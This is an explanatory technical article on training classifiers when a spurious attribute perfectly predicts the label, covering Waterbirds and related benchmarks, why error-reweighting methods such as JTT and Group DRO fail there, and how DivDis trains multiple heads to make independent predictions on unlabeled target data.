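# Learning when a spurious attribute is perfectly correlated with the label: diversification methods and their assumptions

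## Spurious attributes, groups and complete correlation

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to assign a label to an input, such as the kind of bird in a photograph. A spurious correlation is a pattern in those examples that helps to predict the label but may not hold where people later use the classifier. If most training photographs of ducks show a pond, a classifier can score well by recognizing ponds. Most remedies need at least a few training examples that break the pattern, such as ducks on a lawn. A small family of methods, most of them published between 2021 and 2023, addresses the harder case in which the training set contains no such examples. These methods train several classifiers that all fit the labels but differ from one another, and a later step chooses among them.

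The usual illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cropping birds from one photograph collection and placing them on scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The backgrounds show either water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

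The kind of bird is the core feature here, the property of the input that should determine the label. The background is the spurious attribute because it predicts the label in training but may not elsewhere. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The two that break the usual correlation are the minority groups, and together they contain 240 of the 4,795 training images.

| Group | Training images | Label implied by the bird | Label implied by the background |
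|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | landbird | landbird |
| Landbird on water | 184 | landbird | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | waterbird | landbird |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | waterbird | waterbird |

Some papers reverse the group names for these counts. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) lists the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water and the 184 as waterbirds on land, and a table in *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) has the same swap. The 95% rule can't be used to tell which naming is correct, because 184 is 5% of one class and 56 is 5% of the other under either naming. The table above follows Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset and identify the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land.

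A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%, but would get every minority image wrong. Because average accuracy hides this failure, researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious attribute. For the background rule, it is zero. To measure worst-group accuracy reliably, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets.

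Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), ignores groups. It seeks the labeling rule h that minimizes the average loss on the labeled data, (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ penalizes predicting h(xᵢ) when the label is yᵢ. The 240 minority images contribute one in twenty of the terms in that sum. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network (a ResNet-50) this way on Waterbirds, it reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy. The network labeled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it fitted those 56 without learning a rule that worked on new ones. In a second run, the researchers penalized large weights so heavily that the network could no longer fit every training image. Average training accuracy was still 97.6%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% on the training set and 21.3% on the test set.

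### Deleting the 240 images

Deleting the minority images leaves 4,555, all of them landbirds on land or waterbirds on water. This is complete correlation, in which the spurious attribute predicts every training label and the minority groups are empty. Let b be the rule that labels an image by its bird, and a the rule that labels it by its background. Then b(xᵢ) = a(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training image, so any loss that compares predictions with labels is the same for both rules. The losses remain equal even if we collect more images from the same source or hold some out for validation.

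Lee and colleagues express the difference using the set of all rules whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most a small number ε. In the original Waterbirds, the background rule misclassifies one image in twenty, so a small enough ε excludes it. Under complete correlation, the background rule remains in the set even at ε = 0.

Four different rules fit the training set perfectly, even if a rule may use only the bird and the background, because the labels settle the answer for two groups and leave it open for the other two. The four are a, b, the rule that answers "waterbird" only when both the bird and the background indicate it, and the rule that answers "waterbird" when either does. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the complete case as a separate problem from the incomplete one. In the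 incomplete case, some labeled examples favor the right rule, however weakly, but in the complete case the training data do not determine it, so the missing information has to come from another source.

Examples on which a and b disagree may come from the setting where people will use the model. Researchers call the labeled training set the source data and the data from this later setting, which usually have no labels, the target data. For example, a and b give different answers on a target image of a gull in a forest. Even without a label, the image shows that there are two rules to choose between, though not which answer is right.

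How often such images occur matters a good deal. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines the spurious ratio of a dataset as the share of its examples on which the spurious rule agrees with the true labeling. The Waterbirds training set has a spurious ratio of 0.95, which rises to 1 when the 240 images are removed, and the balanced validation set has a ratio of 0.5. Other papers report the mix rate, the share of unlabeled examples on which the core feature and the spurious attribute imply different labels. With two features, the mix rate is one minus the spurious ratio of the unlabeled data. Confusingly, the "mix ratio" in Lee and colleagues' experiments describes the labeled source data, where 0 means complete correlation.

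The deletion has a large effect on ordinary training. Lee and colleagues ran ERM on the reduced Waterbirds and measured a worst-group accuracy of 7.0%, where random guessing would give 50%. (Methods that look for minority examples through a model's errors do not fix this problem, for reasons explained in the next section.) Both rules had the same training loss, so the loss cannot explain why the network came so close to the background rule.

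Real datasets tend to come close to complete correlation without reaching it. Many chest X-rays of patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can therefore learn to detect the drain and then do worse on untreated patients. The correlation is incomplete because some X-rays show the disease without a drain.

### Simplicity bias

The usual explanation for ERM's choice is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made this idea precise by building datasets in which they could measure each feature's simplicity. They counted the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. On a "linear" coordinate, positive examples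 lie on one side of zero and negative examples on the other, so the boundary needs only one piece. On a "5-slab" coordinate, the two classes alternate across five separate stretches of the line, so it needs four.

Each coordinate predicted the label perfectly. To find out which ones a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a coordinate's values across examples, which breaks its link with the label, and measured how the predictions changed. In one experiment, the data had one linear coordinate and 249 five-slab coordinates. Shuffling all 249 left the network's ranking of positive over negative examples perfect, while shuffling the linear coordinate reduced it to chance. When the researchers removed the linear coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy with the slabs, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

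They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and d − 2 noise coordinates. With high probability, gradient descent makes the weights on the linear coordinate roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate, which barely change from their initial values. The preference can lower accuracy even on data from the same distribution as the training set. When the linear coordinate was noisy and allowed only 95% accuracy, while each slab coordinate allowed 100%, fully connected networks still used the linear one and scored about 95% on the test set.

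It is less certain how far this applies to photographs. Shah and colleagues used data they had designed for the purpose, and they conjecture that the result extends to other datasets. They also hypothesize that spurious attributes are usually the simple ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because the field had no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. The 7.0% on the reduced Waterbirds is consistent with a forest being easier to recognize than a species of bird, but it does not measure simplicity independently.

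The bias toward simple features does harm only when the core feature is more complex than the spurious one. In that case, training the same network several times from different random starting points helps little. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of such networks still relied exclusively on the simplest feature in their datasets. Learning a second rule from the same labels therefore seems to require deliberately encouraging it during training.

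### The test beds

Researchers study complete correlation on a handful of datasets, nearly all artificial, because this is easiest when the experimenter controls the correlation.

Lee and colleagues made three completely correlated datasets from existing benchmarks by removing the minority groups from the source data. The suffix CC in the datasets' names stands for "complete correlation". Waterbirds-CC is the reduced dataset described above. Its unlabeled target data is the original Waterbirds validation set, in which half of the images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

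CelebA-CC uses photographs of celebrities' faces, which come with 40 yes-or-no annotations. In the original benchmark of Sagawa and colleagues the label is hair color and the spurious attribute is gender, and the smallest group consists of 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. Lee and colleagues chose other attributes, and made four tasks out of them:

- a slightly open mouth as the label, with lipstick as the spurious attribute
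- attractiveness, with smiling
- wavy hair, with high cheekbones
- heavy makeup, with big lips

ERM's worst-group accuracy depends on the choice of pair, and is 71.9% on the wavy-hair task but 23.0% on the makeup task. Different papers use different pairs under the name CelebA-CC, so their figures are comparable only where the pairs match.

In MultiNLI-CC, the model must decide whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", because crowdworkers often used negations when writing contradictions. The full training set has 206,175 sentence pairs in six groups, the smallest of which consists of 1,521 entailments that contain a negation. A binary attribute cannot distinguish three labels, so the correlation in the reduced version can be complete only in the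 sense that negation separates contradictions from the other two labels.

The simplest test bed is a square in the plane, with the horizontal coordinate x₁ and the vertical coordinate x₂ both running from −1 to 1. In Lee and colleagues' version, the source data fill two opposite quadrants, with class 0 in the upper left and class 1 in the lower right. The target data fill all four quadrants, and the true class depends only on whether x₁ is positive. A rule that assigns class 1 when x₂ is negative fits the source data equally well but is right on only half of the target square. The diagonal rule, which assigns class 1 when x₁ > x₂, also fits the source data and is right on three quarters of the square. Neither coordinate is simpler than the other, and the experimenter decides which one is the core feature. Benoit and colleagues reuse the task for their analysis and assume that ERM finds the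 wrong one.

The remaining test beds are built from simple pictures. In the Colored MNIST used in *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022), each of the ten handwritten digits has its own color throughout the training set, so every 1 is pink and every 5 is orange. At test time the colors are random and the label follows the shape. In other datasets of the same name, color is only partly predictive. The paired-image sets join two pictures into one. In MNIST-CIFAR, introduced by Shah and colleagues, a handwritten zero always accompanies a photograph of a car and a handwritten one always accompanies a photograph of a truck. The photograph is the core feature. Several standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Pagliardini and colleagues added a version with coats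 and dresses from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures.

On these three sets ERM does about as well as guessing. Pagliardini and colleagues report test accuracies of 12.3% on Colored MNIST, where chance is 10%, and of 52.9% and 50.0% on the clothing and vehicle pairs, where chance is 50%. For each set they also prepared unlabeled data from the test distribution and unlabeled data containing only categories absent from training, such as digits paired with frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks. The second kind can be used to test whether a method needs unlabeled examples of the categories it will have to classify.

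Their Waterbirds experiments, by contrast, use the standard dataset, including its 240 minority images. ERM reaches 86.0% test accuracy there, but this figure is for incomplete correlation and does not apply to Waterbirds-CC.

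## Why methods that look for errors find nothing

The standard Waterbirds dataset contains 240 minority images, and several methods raise worst-group accuracy by finding such images and giving them more weight. Three of these methods, Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and Environment Inference for Invariant Learning, use the behavior of a first model instead of group labels for the training set. A network tends to learn an easy spurious attribute early in training, so the images it still gets wrong at that stage are often the ones that break the correlation. When the 240 images are removed, a network that uses only the background makes no mistakes on the training set, so these methods have no errors to use.

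### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the simplest of the three. Their method, JTT, trains a first model by ERM for T epochs (passes through the training data) and collects the error set E, which consists of the training examples that this model misclassifies. It then trains a second model h to minimize

λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

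where λ sets the extra weight on the errors. On the standard Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 72.6% for ERM when the researchers tuned both for that measure.

If the first model is right on every training example, E is empty, the first sum is zero, and the objective reduces to ordinary ERM for any value of λ. This can happen on the standard Waterbirds too, because a large network eventually memorizes the exceptions. Liu and colleagues therefore stop training the first model early. Worst-group accuracy was high when they stopped after 40 to 60 epochs and fell when they stopped much earlier or later. The method thus assumes that the network learns the background before it memorizes the birds that contradict it.

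Early stopping also keeps the error set from being empty under complete correlation, but the set then contains only majority-group images. Liu and colleagues' figures for the standard dataset suggest which images these would be. Their error set contained 87.5% of the 56 waterbirds on land, and these made up 19.1% of the set, so it held about 257 images. From the rates they give for the other groups, about 69 were landbirds on water, 136 were waterbirds on water and 4 were landbirds on land, so more than half of the errors were already majority images. If we delete the minority groups and suppose that the first model makes the same mistakes on the rest, JTT gives extra weight to about 140 images, nearly all of them waterbirds on water.

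Liu and colleagues suspect that the network did poorly on these images because waterbirds are the rarer class. Giving the images extra weight did help on the standard dataset, where worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% without it. But the bird and the background imply the same label in each of these images, so extra copies don't favor a rule based on the bird over one based on the background.

### Learning from Failure

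In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption about learning order before building on it. They colored handwritten digits so that color and digit nearly always matched. A network trained to name the digit scored only 50.3% on data without the correlation, compared with 96.4% for one trained on uncorrelated data. When they instead trained a network to name the color, the correlation with the digit did almost no harm. For the network trained to name the digit from correlated data, the loss on examples that followed the correlation quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later.

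Their method trains two networks side by side. The biased network B minimizes (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. Examples that B already gets right therefore have more influence on it, which strengthens its early habits. The second network, D, trains on cross-entropy (CE) with a weight on each example:

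W(x) = CE_B(x) / (CE_B(x) + CE_D(x)).

If B misclassifies a waterbird on land, that image has a weight near 1. An image has a weight near 0 if B's loss on it is much lower than D's.

Under complete correlation, B can fit every training example, so CE_B can approach zero on all of them. If D's loss falls more slowly, all the weights are close to zero and D hardly learns. If the two networks fit the data equally well, every weight is 1/2, which amounts to ordinary training with smaller steps. Between these extremes, the weights reflect only how B's loss on each majority example compares with D's.

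Nam and colleagues explicitly assume that the training set contains exceptions. On the colored digits, their method's accuracy on uncorrelated data fell from 85.4% to 63.4% as they reduced the share of exceptions from 5% to 0.5%. ERM's accuracy fell further, from 77.6% to 35.3%, so their method was still useful when exceptions were very rare.

One of their experiments seems to show a gain even when the training data contain no exceptions to the correlation. They collected photographs of six actions in typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall and diving underwater, and tested on photographs of the same actions in other places. Their method scored 63.0%, compared with 51.9% for ERM. They attribute the gain to the extra weight their method puts on relatively hard training images. But the correlation may not have been complete in the sense used here, since nobody checked whether a rule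 based only on the place would label every training photograph correctly. A photograph of climbing counts as typical whether the rock wall fills the frame or is barely visible, but a network is more likely to use the climber to classify it when the wall is barely visible.

### Environment inference

Another family of methods looks for a rule that works equally well in several environments, which are subsets of the data that differ in how the spurious attribute relates to the label. These methods normally need someone to specify each example's environment. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) instead infers the environments from a first model, called the reference model.

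Suppose there are two classes, y = 0 and y = 1, and the reference model gives each image a score s, positive for class 1 and negative for class 0. The method multiplies all scores by a number w and computes the slope of the loss in each environment with respect to w at w = 1. If the reference model relies on the background, larger scores would reduce its loss on images whose background matches the bird, and smaller scores would reduce its loss on the other images. The method divides the images into two environments so that the sum of the absolute values of the two slopes is as large as possible. It then trains a new model from scratch that has to do well in both environments.

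For a single image, the slope is (p − y)s, where p is the probability that the model gives to class 1. The slope is negative if the model classifies the image correctly and positive if it does not. The best split therefore puts the correctly classified images in one environment and the misclassified images in the other. Creager and colleagues prove that, for a reference model that uses only the spurious attribute, the split that most strongly violates invariance separates the examples whose label agrees with the attribute from those whose label does not. Under complete correlation, this second environment is empty. If the reference model makes no mistakes, all the slopes are negative, so their sizes add up to the same total however we divide the images, and every split is equally good.

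This method also depends on learning order. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues trained the reference model for only one epoch, because longer training gave worse results. With that model, they raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%.

They also showed that environment inference can fail if the first model learns the core feature. In a two-class version of the colored digits, they controlled how often the label contradicted the digit's shape. When this happened in a quarter of the examples, color was the better predictor in training, ERM learned color, and the inferred environments raised test accuracy from 13.8% to 68.4%. When it happened in fewer than a tenth, ERM learned shape and did well, but environment inference failed. Environment inference worked at every noise level when the researchers supplied a reference model programmed to use color.

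### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, does not have to find the minority examples because it receives the group label of every training example. It minimizes the largest of the groups' average losses:

max over g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n_g is the number of examples in group g. This is the same as minimizing the loss on the worst possible mixture of the groups. In the standard Waterbirds, that mixture can consist entirely of waterbirds on land, even though there are only 56 of them.

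Under complete correlation, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, so the other two groups have no examples and no average loss. Group DRO then minimizes the larger of the two classes' average losses. This counteracts the imbalance between 3,498 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds, but the background still predicts the label perfectly however the two groups are weighted.

Creager and colleagues arrived at the same objective by accident in an experiment on toxic online comments. The reference model that did best in their tuning gave every comment the same label, so its errors were all the comments in the other class. Group DRO on the resulting environments balanced the classes and still raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%. An improvement over ERM therefore doesn't show that a method has found the minority groups.

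### Why reweighting cannot identify the right rule

The same argument covers all four methods. Let f and g be two rules that give the same output on every source example. Then for any weights wᵢ,

Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) = Σ wᵢ ℓ(g(xᵢ), yᵢ),

because the two sums are equal term by term. It makes no difference whether the weights come from group labels, from another model's errors or from the loss at some early epoch. The largest group average is also the same for f and g, and so is any penalty that depends only on outputs and labels.

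If the minority groups are deleted, someone who wants to classify backgrounds rather than birds would have the same training images with the same labels, apart from the names of the two classes. A method that uses only this training set would produce the same model for both tasks, so the model must misclassify a gull in a forest on at least one of them.

Reweighting can still have an effect, because real networks differ in confidence even when they assign the same labels, and new weights can lead training to a different solution. Extra weight on photographs with murky backgrounds might lead a network to rely more on the bird. But we cannot tell from the source data, including any held out for validation, whether such a change is an improvement. Lee and colleagues conclude that the learner should keep several rules and use information from outside the source data to choose among them.

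JTT and Learning from Failure already use some outside information. Liu and colleagues chose the settings for both methods on a validation set with group labels, which included minority examples. When they tuned for average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the standard Waterbirds dataset fell from 86.7% to 62.5% for JTT and from 78.0% to 44.1% for Learning from Failure. When the correlation is complete, labeled minority examples could still guide the choice of settings, or a researcher could retrain part of the network on them.

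### Measured results

Lee and colleagues ran ERM, JTT and Group DRO on their completely correlated datasets. They did not run Learning from Failure or environment inference, so the argument about those two methods relies on the formulas above. Every column of numbers in the table except the first gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds-CC, average | Waterbirds-CC | CelebA-CC, mouth and lipstick | CelebA-CC, attractiveness and smiling | MultiNLI-CC |
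|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| ERM | 60.5% | 7.0% | 57.0% | 41.1% | 22.8% |
| JTT | 44.6% | 26.5% | 51.2% | 59.8% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 55.6% | 47.1% | 59.3% | 61.3% | 39.8% |

On Waterbirds-CC, both JTT and Group DRO do much better than ERM on the worst group but worse than guessing. Their average accuracies suggest that neither network learned to recognize the birds, since a network that did would score well on all four groups. Group DRO averages only 55.6%, so it seems to rely less on the background without having learned a good rule to replace it. DivDis, the method Lee and colleagues propose, reaches 82.4% on the worst group.

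The effect of class balancing also varies between tasks. On the wavy-hair version of CelebA-CC, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 83.7%, but on the makeup version it scored 21.7%, slightly below ERM's 23.0%. We would expect this if the new weights change the solution without directing it toward the core feature.

The JTT figures of 44.6% and 26.5% may be unreliable. The same pair also appears in the paper as JTT's result on the lipstick task, for which the main results give 51.2% on the worst group. One of the entries is probably a copying error.

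Lee and colleagues also put correlation-breaking examples back into the labeled data of MNIST-CIFAR. This raises the mix ratio of the labeled data from 0 toward 1, the value at which digit and photograph are unrelated, as they are in the target data. The mix rate of the unlabeled data stays at about one half. At a mix ratio of 0, ERM, JTT and Group DRO did no better than guessing, while DivDis exceeded 75%. The gap narrowed as the ratio increased, and the methods reached similar accuracy once the labeled data resembled the target data. The architecture and the task stayed the same, so ERM, JTT and Group DRO failed at 0 because the labeled data had no correlation-breaking examples.

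### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods find minority examples without needing the first model to make mistakes. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trains a network on the standard Waterbirds dataset until it converges, then blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted class changes. The idea is that the network classifies most images by their background, which survives blurring, but memorizes the exceptions from details that blurring destroys. Blurring flagged about 70% of the images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. When Kumar used the flags to rebalance training, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true group labels gave 85.8%. These figures come from one dataset and one training run.

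The detector thus avoids the empty error set, but it still needs minority images. Of the 462 images it flagged, 293 belonged to the majority groups. If a network trained without the 240 minority images reacted to blur in the same way, the detector would flag only those 293, and rebalancing would give extra weight to majority images that are sensitive to blur.

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the positions of examples in the network's feature space. It treats an example as a minority example if it lies closer to the center of another class than to the center of its own, and takes the presence of such examples as the sign of a spurious feature. It then learns a transformation that moves each class toward a center estimated with equal weight on its majority and minority examples. Its mathematical model requires the spurious attribute to match the label with a probability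 below 1. The method leaves out any class in which it finds no minority examples. If it finds none in any class, the data term of its loss is zero and only a penalty on the size of the transformation remains. The test therefore cannot distinguish complete correlation from the absence of a spurious feature.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) also use learning order. They train a deliberately biased model, record each example's loss at every epoch and split the examples into two clusters by their loss curves. The high-loss cluster is supposed to contain the examples without the spurious attribute. For a simplified network, they prove that the expected loss early in training is below log 2 on majority examples and above log 2 on minority examples, provided that the spurious feature is strong enough. If there are no minority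 examples, only the bound for majority examples is relevant, and the clustering step still returns two clusters, both containing only majority examples.

Fazla and Hashemi tested the method on colored digits with a 99.5% correlation. Training on the tenth of the data it selected gave 83.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 56.6% for class-balanced ERM on all the data. Detection methods now make much better use of a few exceptions, but all three of these methods still need some.

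### Several environments without diversity

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that collecting labeled data from more environments solves the problem only if the relationship between the spurious features and the label varies across them. In their model, the label Y is a linear function of the core features plus noise, and the spurious features in environment e equal μₑY plus noise, where the vector μₑ describes how strongly each spurious feature follows the label. If μₑ is the same in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the core features.

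If the environments do differ, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures the size of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the data required. This result also assumes that the differences cover every direction in which the spurious features can vary, which requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions. With fewer environments, the core features may still be identifiable if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

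The spurious features in this model are noisy, so the theorem does not strictly cover complete correlation, but the same reasoning applies. Every subset of a completely correlated dataset is also completely correlated, so no split of Waterbirds-CC can produce environments in which the background relates differently to the label. Adding photographs from new locations would not help either if they showed every waterbird on water and every landbird on land.

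Even diverse environments may not be enough in practice. Zhou and colleagues construct cases where an exhaustive search finds the core feature from a moderate number of examples but, assuming a certain search problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can. They have not proved that assumption, and the result concerns worst cases rather than typical image datasets.

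## DivDis: training heads to give independent predictions

DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", uses unlabeled target data to supply information that the source labels lack. It trains one network with several outputs. Each output has to fit the source labels, but the predictions of any two outputs should be statistically independent on target images. Someone then uses a few target labels to pick one of the outputs. Lee and colleagues first presented the method in 2022 and published the final paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023.

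### Near-optimal sets

Let F be the set of all labeling rules that a network can represent, and let L(f) be the expected loss of rule f on the source distribution. The near-optimal set at level ε is

F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }.

On Waterbirds-CC, this set contains the four rules described earlier: the bird rule, the background rule, the "both" rule and the "either" rule. Lee and colleagues argue that a learner should try to cover the whole set. They appeal to the principle of maximum entropy, under which a learner spreads belief evenly over the possibilities that the evidence doesn't rule out.

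That set is far too large to search directly. Lee and colleagues therefore compare rules only by their predictions on an unlabeled target dataset D, and treat two rules as equivalent if

f(x) = g(x) for every x in D.

Two networks with different weights count as one rule if they label every target image the same way. With n target images and two classes, there are therefore at most 2ⁿ rules, which is finite but still a huge number for a few dozen images.

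Which rules we can tell apart depends on D. If D contains only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, all four rules make the same predictions on it. Adding a gull in a forest splits them into two pairs, because the bird rule and the "either" rule predict "waterbird" while the background rule and the "both" rule predict "landbird". Also adding a sparrow on a lake separates the rules within each pair.

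### The network and its losses

A DivDis network has a shared body, which turns an image into a list of features, and N heads, each of which turns those features into class probabilities. Each head is one hypothesis. Because the heads share everything except the last layer, each extra head adds few parameters. In one small network that Lee and colleagues trained, going from two heads to four raised the number of parameters from 3,428 to 3,496.

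Each training step uses a batch of labeled source examples and a batch of unlabeled target examples. On the source batch, each head i has the usual cross-entropy loss L_xent, the average of −ln pᵢ(y | x), where pᵢ(y | x) is the probability the head assigns to the correct label y.

On the target batch, the method computes the mutual information between each pair of heads. This quantity measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's:

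L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ_{u,v} Pᵢⱼ(u, v) ln [ Pᵢⱼ(u, v) / (Pᵢ(u) Pⱼ(v)) ].

Here Pᵢ(u) is the share of target examples that head i assigns to class u, and Pᵢⱼ(u, v) is the share for which head i predicts u and head j predicts v. The code estimates these shares from predicted probabilities because counting hard predictions would give no usable gradient. It estimates Pᵢⱼ(u, v) as the average of pᵢ(u | x) pⱼ(v | x) over the batch, and Pᵢ(u) as the average of pᵢ(u | x). The loss depends only on these averages, so it does not specify which images the heads should disagree on.

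Mutual information has an unwanted minimum. If a head labels every target image "landbird", its prediction reveals nothing about the other head's, and the loss is zero. Lee and colleagues therefore add an optional term that compares each head's label proportions with a chosen prior π:

L_reg(fᵢ) = Σ_u Pᵢ(u) ln [ Pᵢ(u) / π(u) ].

If the source and target data probably have similar label proportions, π can simply be the proportions in the source data. The full objective is

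Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ).

All heads train at the same time. Each step takes about twice as much computation as an ERM step, mostly because the network processes two batches.

Lee and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 for Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, and used λ₁ = 1,000 and λ₂ = 0.1 for MultiNLI-CC. Anyone who reuses these values should check the scale of the loss, because the paper's formula and its printed code scale it differently. Read literally, the formula counts each pair of heads twice. The code counts each pair once and averages over an N × N grid whose other cells are zero, so with two heads it minimizes a quarter of the mutual information.

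### Independence instead of disagreement

Simply rewarding the heads for giving different answers causes a problem. Suppose the four combinations of bird and background are equally common in the target data, and two heads each predict 0 (landbird) or 1 (waterbird). The table shows the shares of the four possible pairs of predictions.

| Relation between the heads | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | Mutual information |
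|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (one uses the bird, the other the background) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Identical | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | ln 2 |
| Exactly opposite | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | ln 2 |

In every row, each head predicts each class half the time, so the product Pᵢ(u) Pⱼ(v) is 1/4 in every cell. For independent heads, each of the four terms is 1/4 × ln(1), or zero. For identical heads, the two nonempty cells each contribute 1/2 × ln(1/2 ÷ 1/4), for a total of ln 2, or about 0.69. Opposite heads have the same two values in the other two cells, so the sum is again ln 2.

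A reward for disagreement would rank the opposite heads first, since they differ on every target image and the independent heads differ on only half. But a head that reverses the background rule still uses only the background. Lee and colleagues prefer independence because complete disagreement does not imply that two heads rely on different features. Mutual information is equally high whether the second head copies the first or exactly reverses it, so both count as equally redundant.

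Half of the target images in this example look like source images, and a reversed head would misclassify them. Rewarding the heads for disagreeing everywhere would therefore conflict with the cross-entropy loss on the source labels, but two heads can be independent without misclassifying any of these images.

We can also work out which pairs of heads reach zero. Two binary predictions are independent exactly when

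P(0, 0) × P(1, 1) = P(0, 1) × P(1, 0).

If both heads fit the source labels, they agree on landbirds on land and on waterbirds on water. Each factor on the left is then at least 1/4, so the left side is at least 1/16. The two factors on the right add to at most 1/2, so the right side is at most 1/16. The sides are equal only if the heads disagree on every minority image and each head predicts "waterbird" for exactly half of them.

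If the heads can use only the bird and the background, the bird rule and the background rule are the only pair that meets this condition. The "both" and "either" rules also disagree on every minority image, so counting disagreements doesn't distinguish the two pairs. But the mutual information between "both" and "either" is about 0.08 rather than zero, because on minority images the "both" rule never predicts "waterbird" and the "either" rule always does. The proportion term also penalizes them if the prior is half and half.

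Real networks can use more than these two features. A pair of heads that divided the minority images by brightness would also reach zero mutual information, as long as each head called half of them waterbirds. Daniels and colleagues list this as a basic limitation of methods that rely on disagreement, since the heads may differ by using unrelated features while still fitting the source labels. DivDis therefore also relies on the network's tendency to use simple, coherent features.

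Daniels and colleagues also point out that DivDis has no term that rewards confident predictions, and they suspect that its heads may learn a blend of two features. A blend is not the best solution in the balanced example, which was chosen so that bird and background are independent in the target data. If one head follows the background and the other gives each class a probability of 50% on every minority image, the mutual information is 0.13, while the correct pair of rules has zero. When bird and background are not independent, the correct pair no longer has zero mutual information, so the method depends on the mix rate.

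### How the heads separate during training

Lee and colleagues followed two heads through training on the four-quadrant task, where the source data lie in only two quadrants of a square. For roughly the first 100 iterations, cross-entropy fell while mutual information rose. The two heads had similar decision boundaries at this stage, close to the one ERM finds.

Before training, neither head's predictions vary much with the input, so they share little information. They come to share more during training because both heads learn the same source labels from the same features and extend them to the empty quadrants in the same way, which makes their predictions nearly identical.

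After about iteration 100, both losses fell together and the boundaries moved apart. One head came to rely on the horizontal coordinate, which determines the true class, and the other on the vertical one. The first head ended with much higher target accuracy than ERM. Both heads could stay accurate on the source data because both rules belong to the near-optimal set.

Benoit and colleagues repeated the experiment with linear classifiers, 500 labeled points and 5,000 unlabeled ones. DivDis again recovered both the true rule and the spurious one when the unlabeled data was spread evenly over the four quadrants.

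Neither coordinate in this task is easier to learn than the other, so the task does not test whether DivDis can overcome simplicity bias. Lee and colleagues therefore made a harder version by adding noise to the horizontal coordinate of the source data. The true rule then made some errors on the source data and was harder to learn than the spurious one, but one of the two heads still found it.

They also compared DivDis with independently trained models on a version with three coordinates, using two, three and five hypotheses. They measured the correlation between each hypothesis's predictions and each coordinate. The independent models used a roughly equal mix of the three coordinates, while the DivDis heads came much closer to using one coordinate each. As in Shah and colleagues' ensembles, starting from different random points was not enough to make the models rely on different features.

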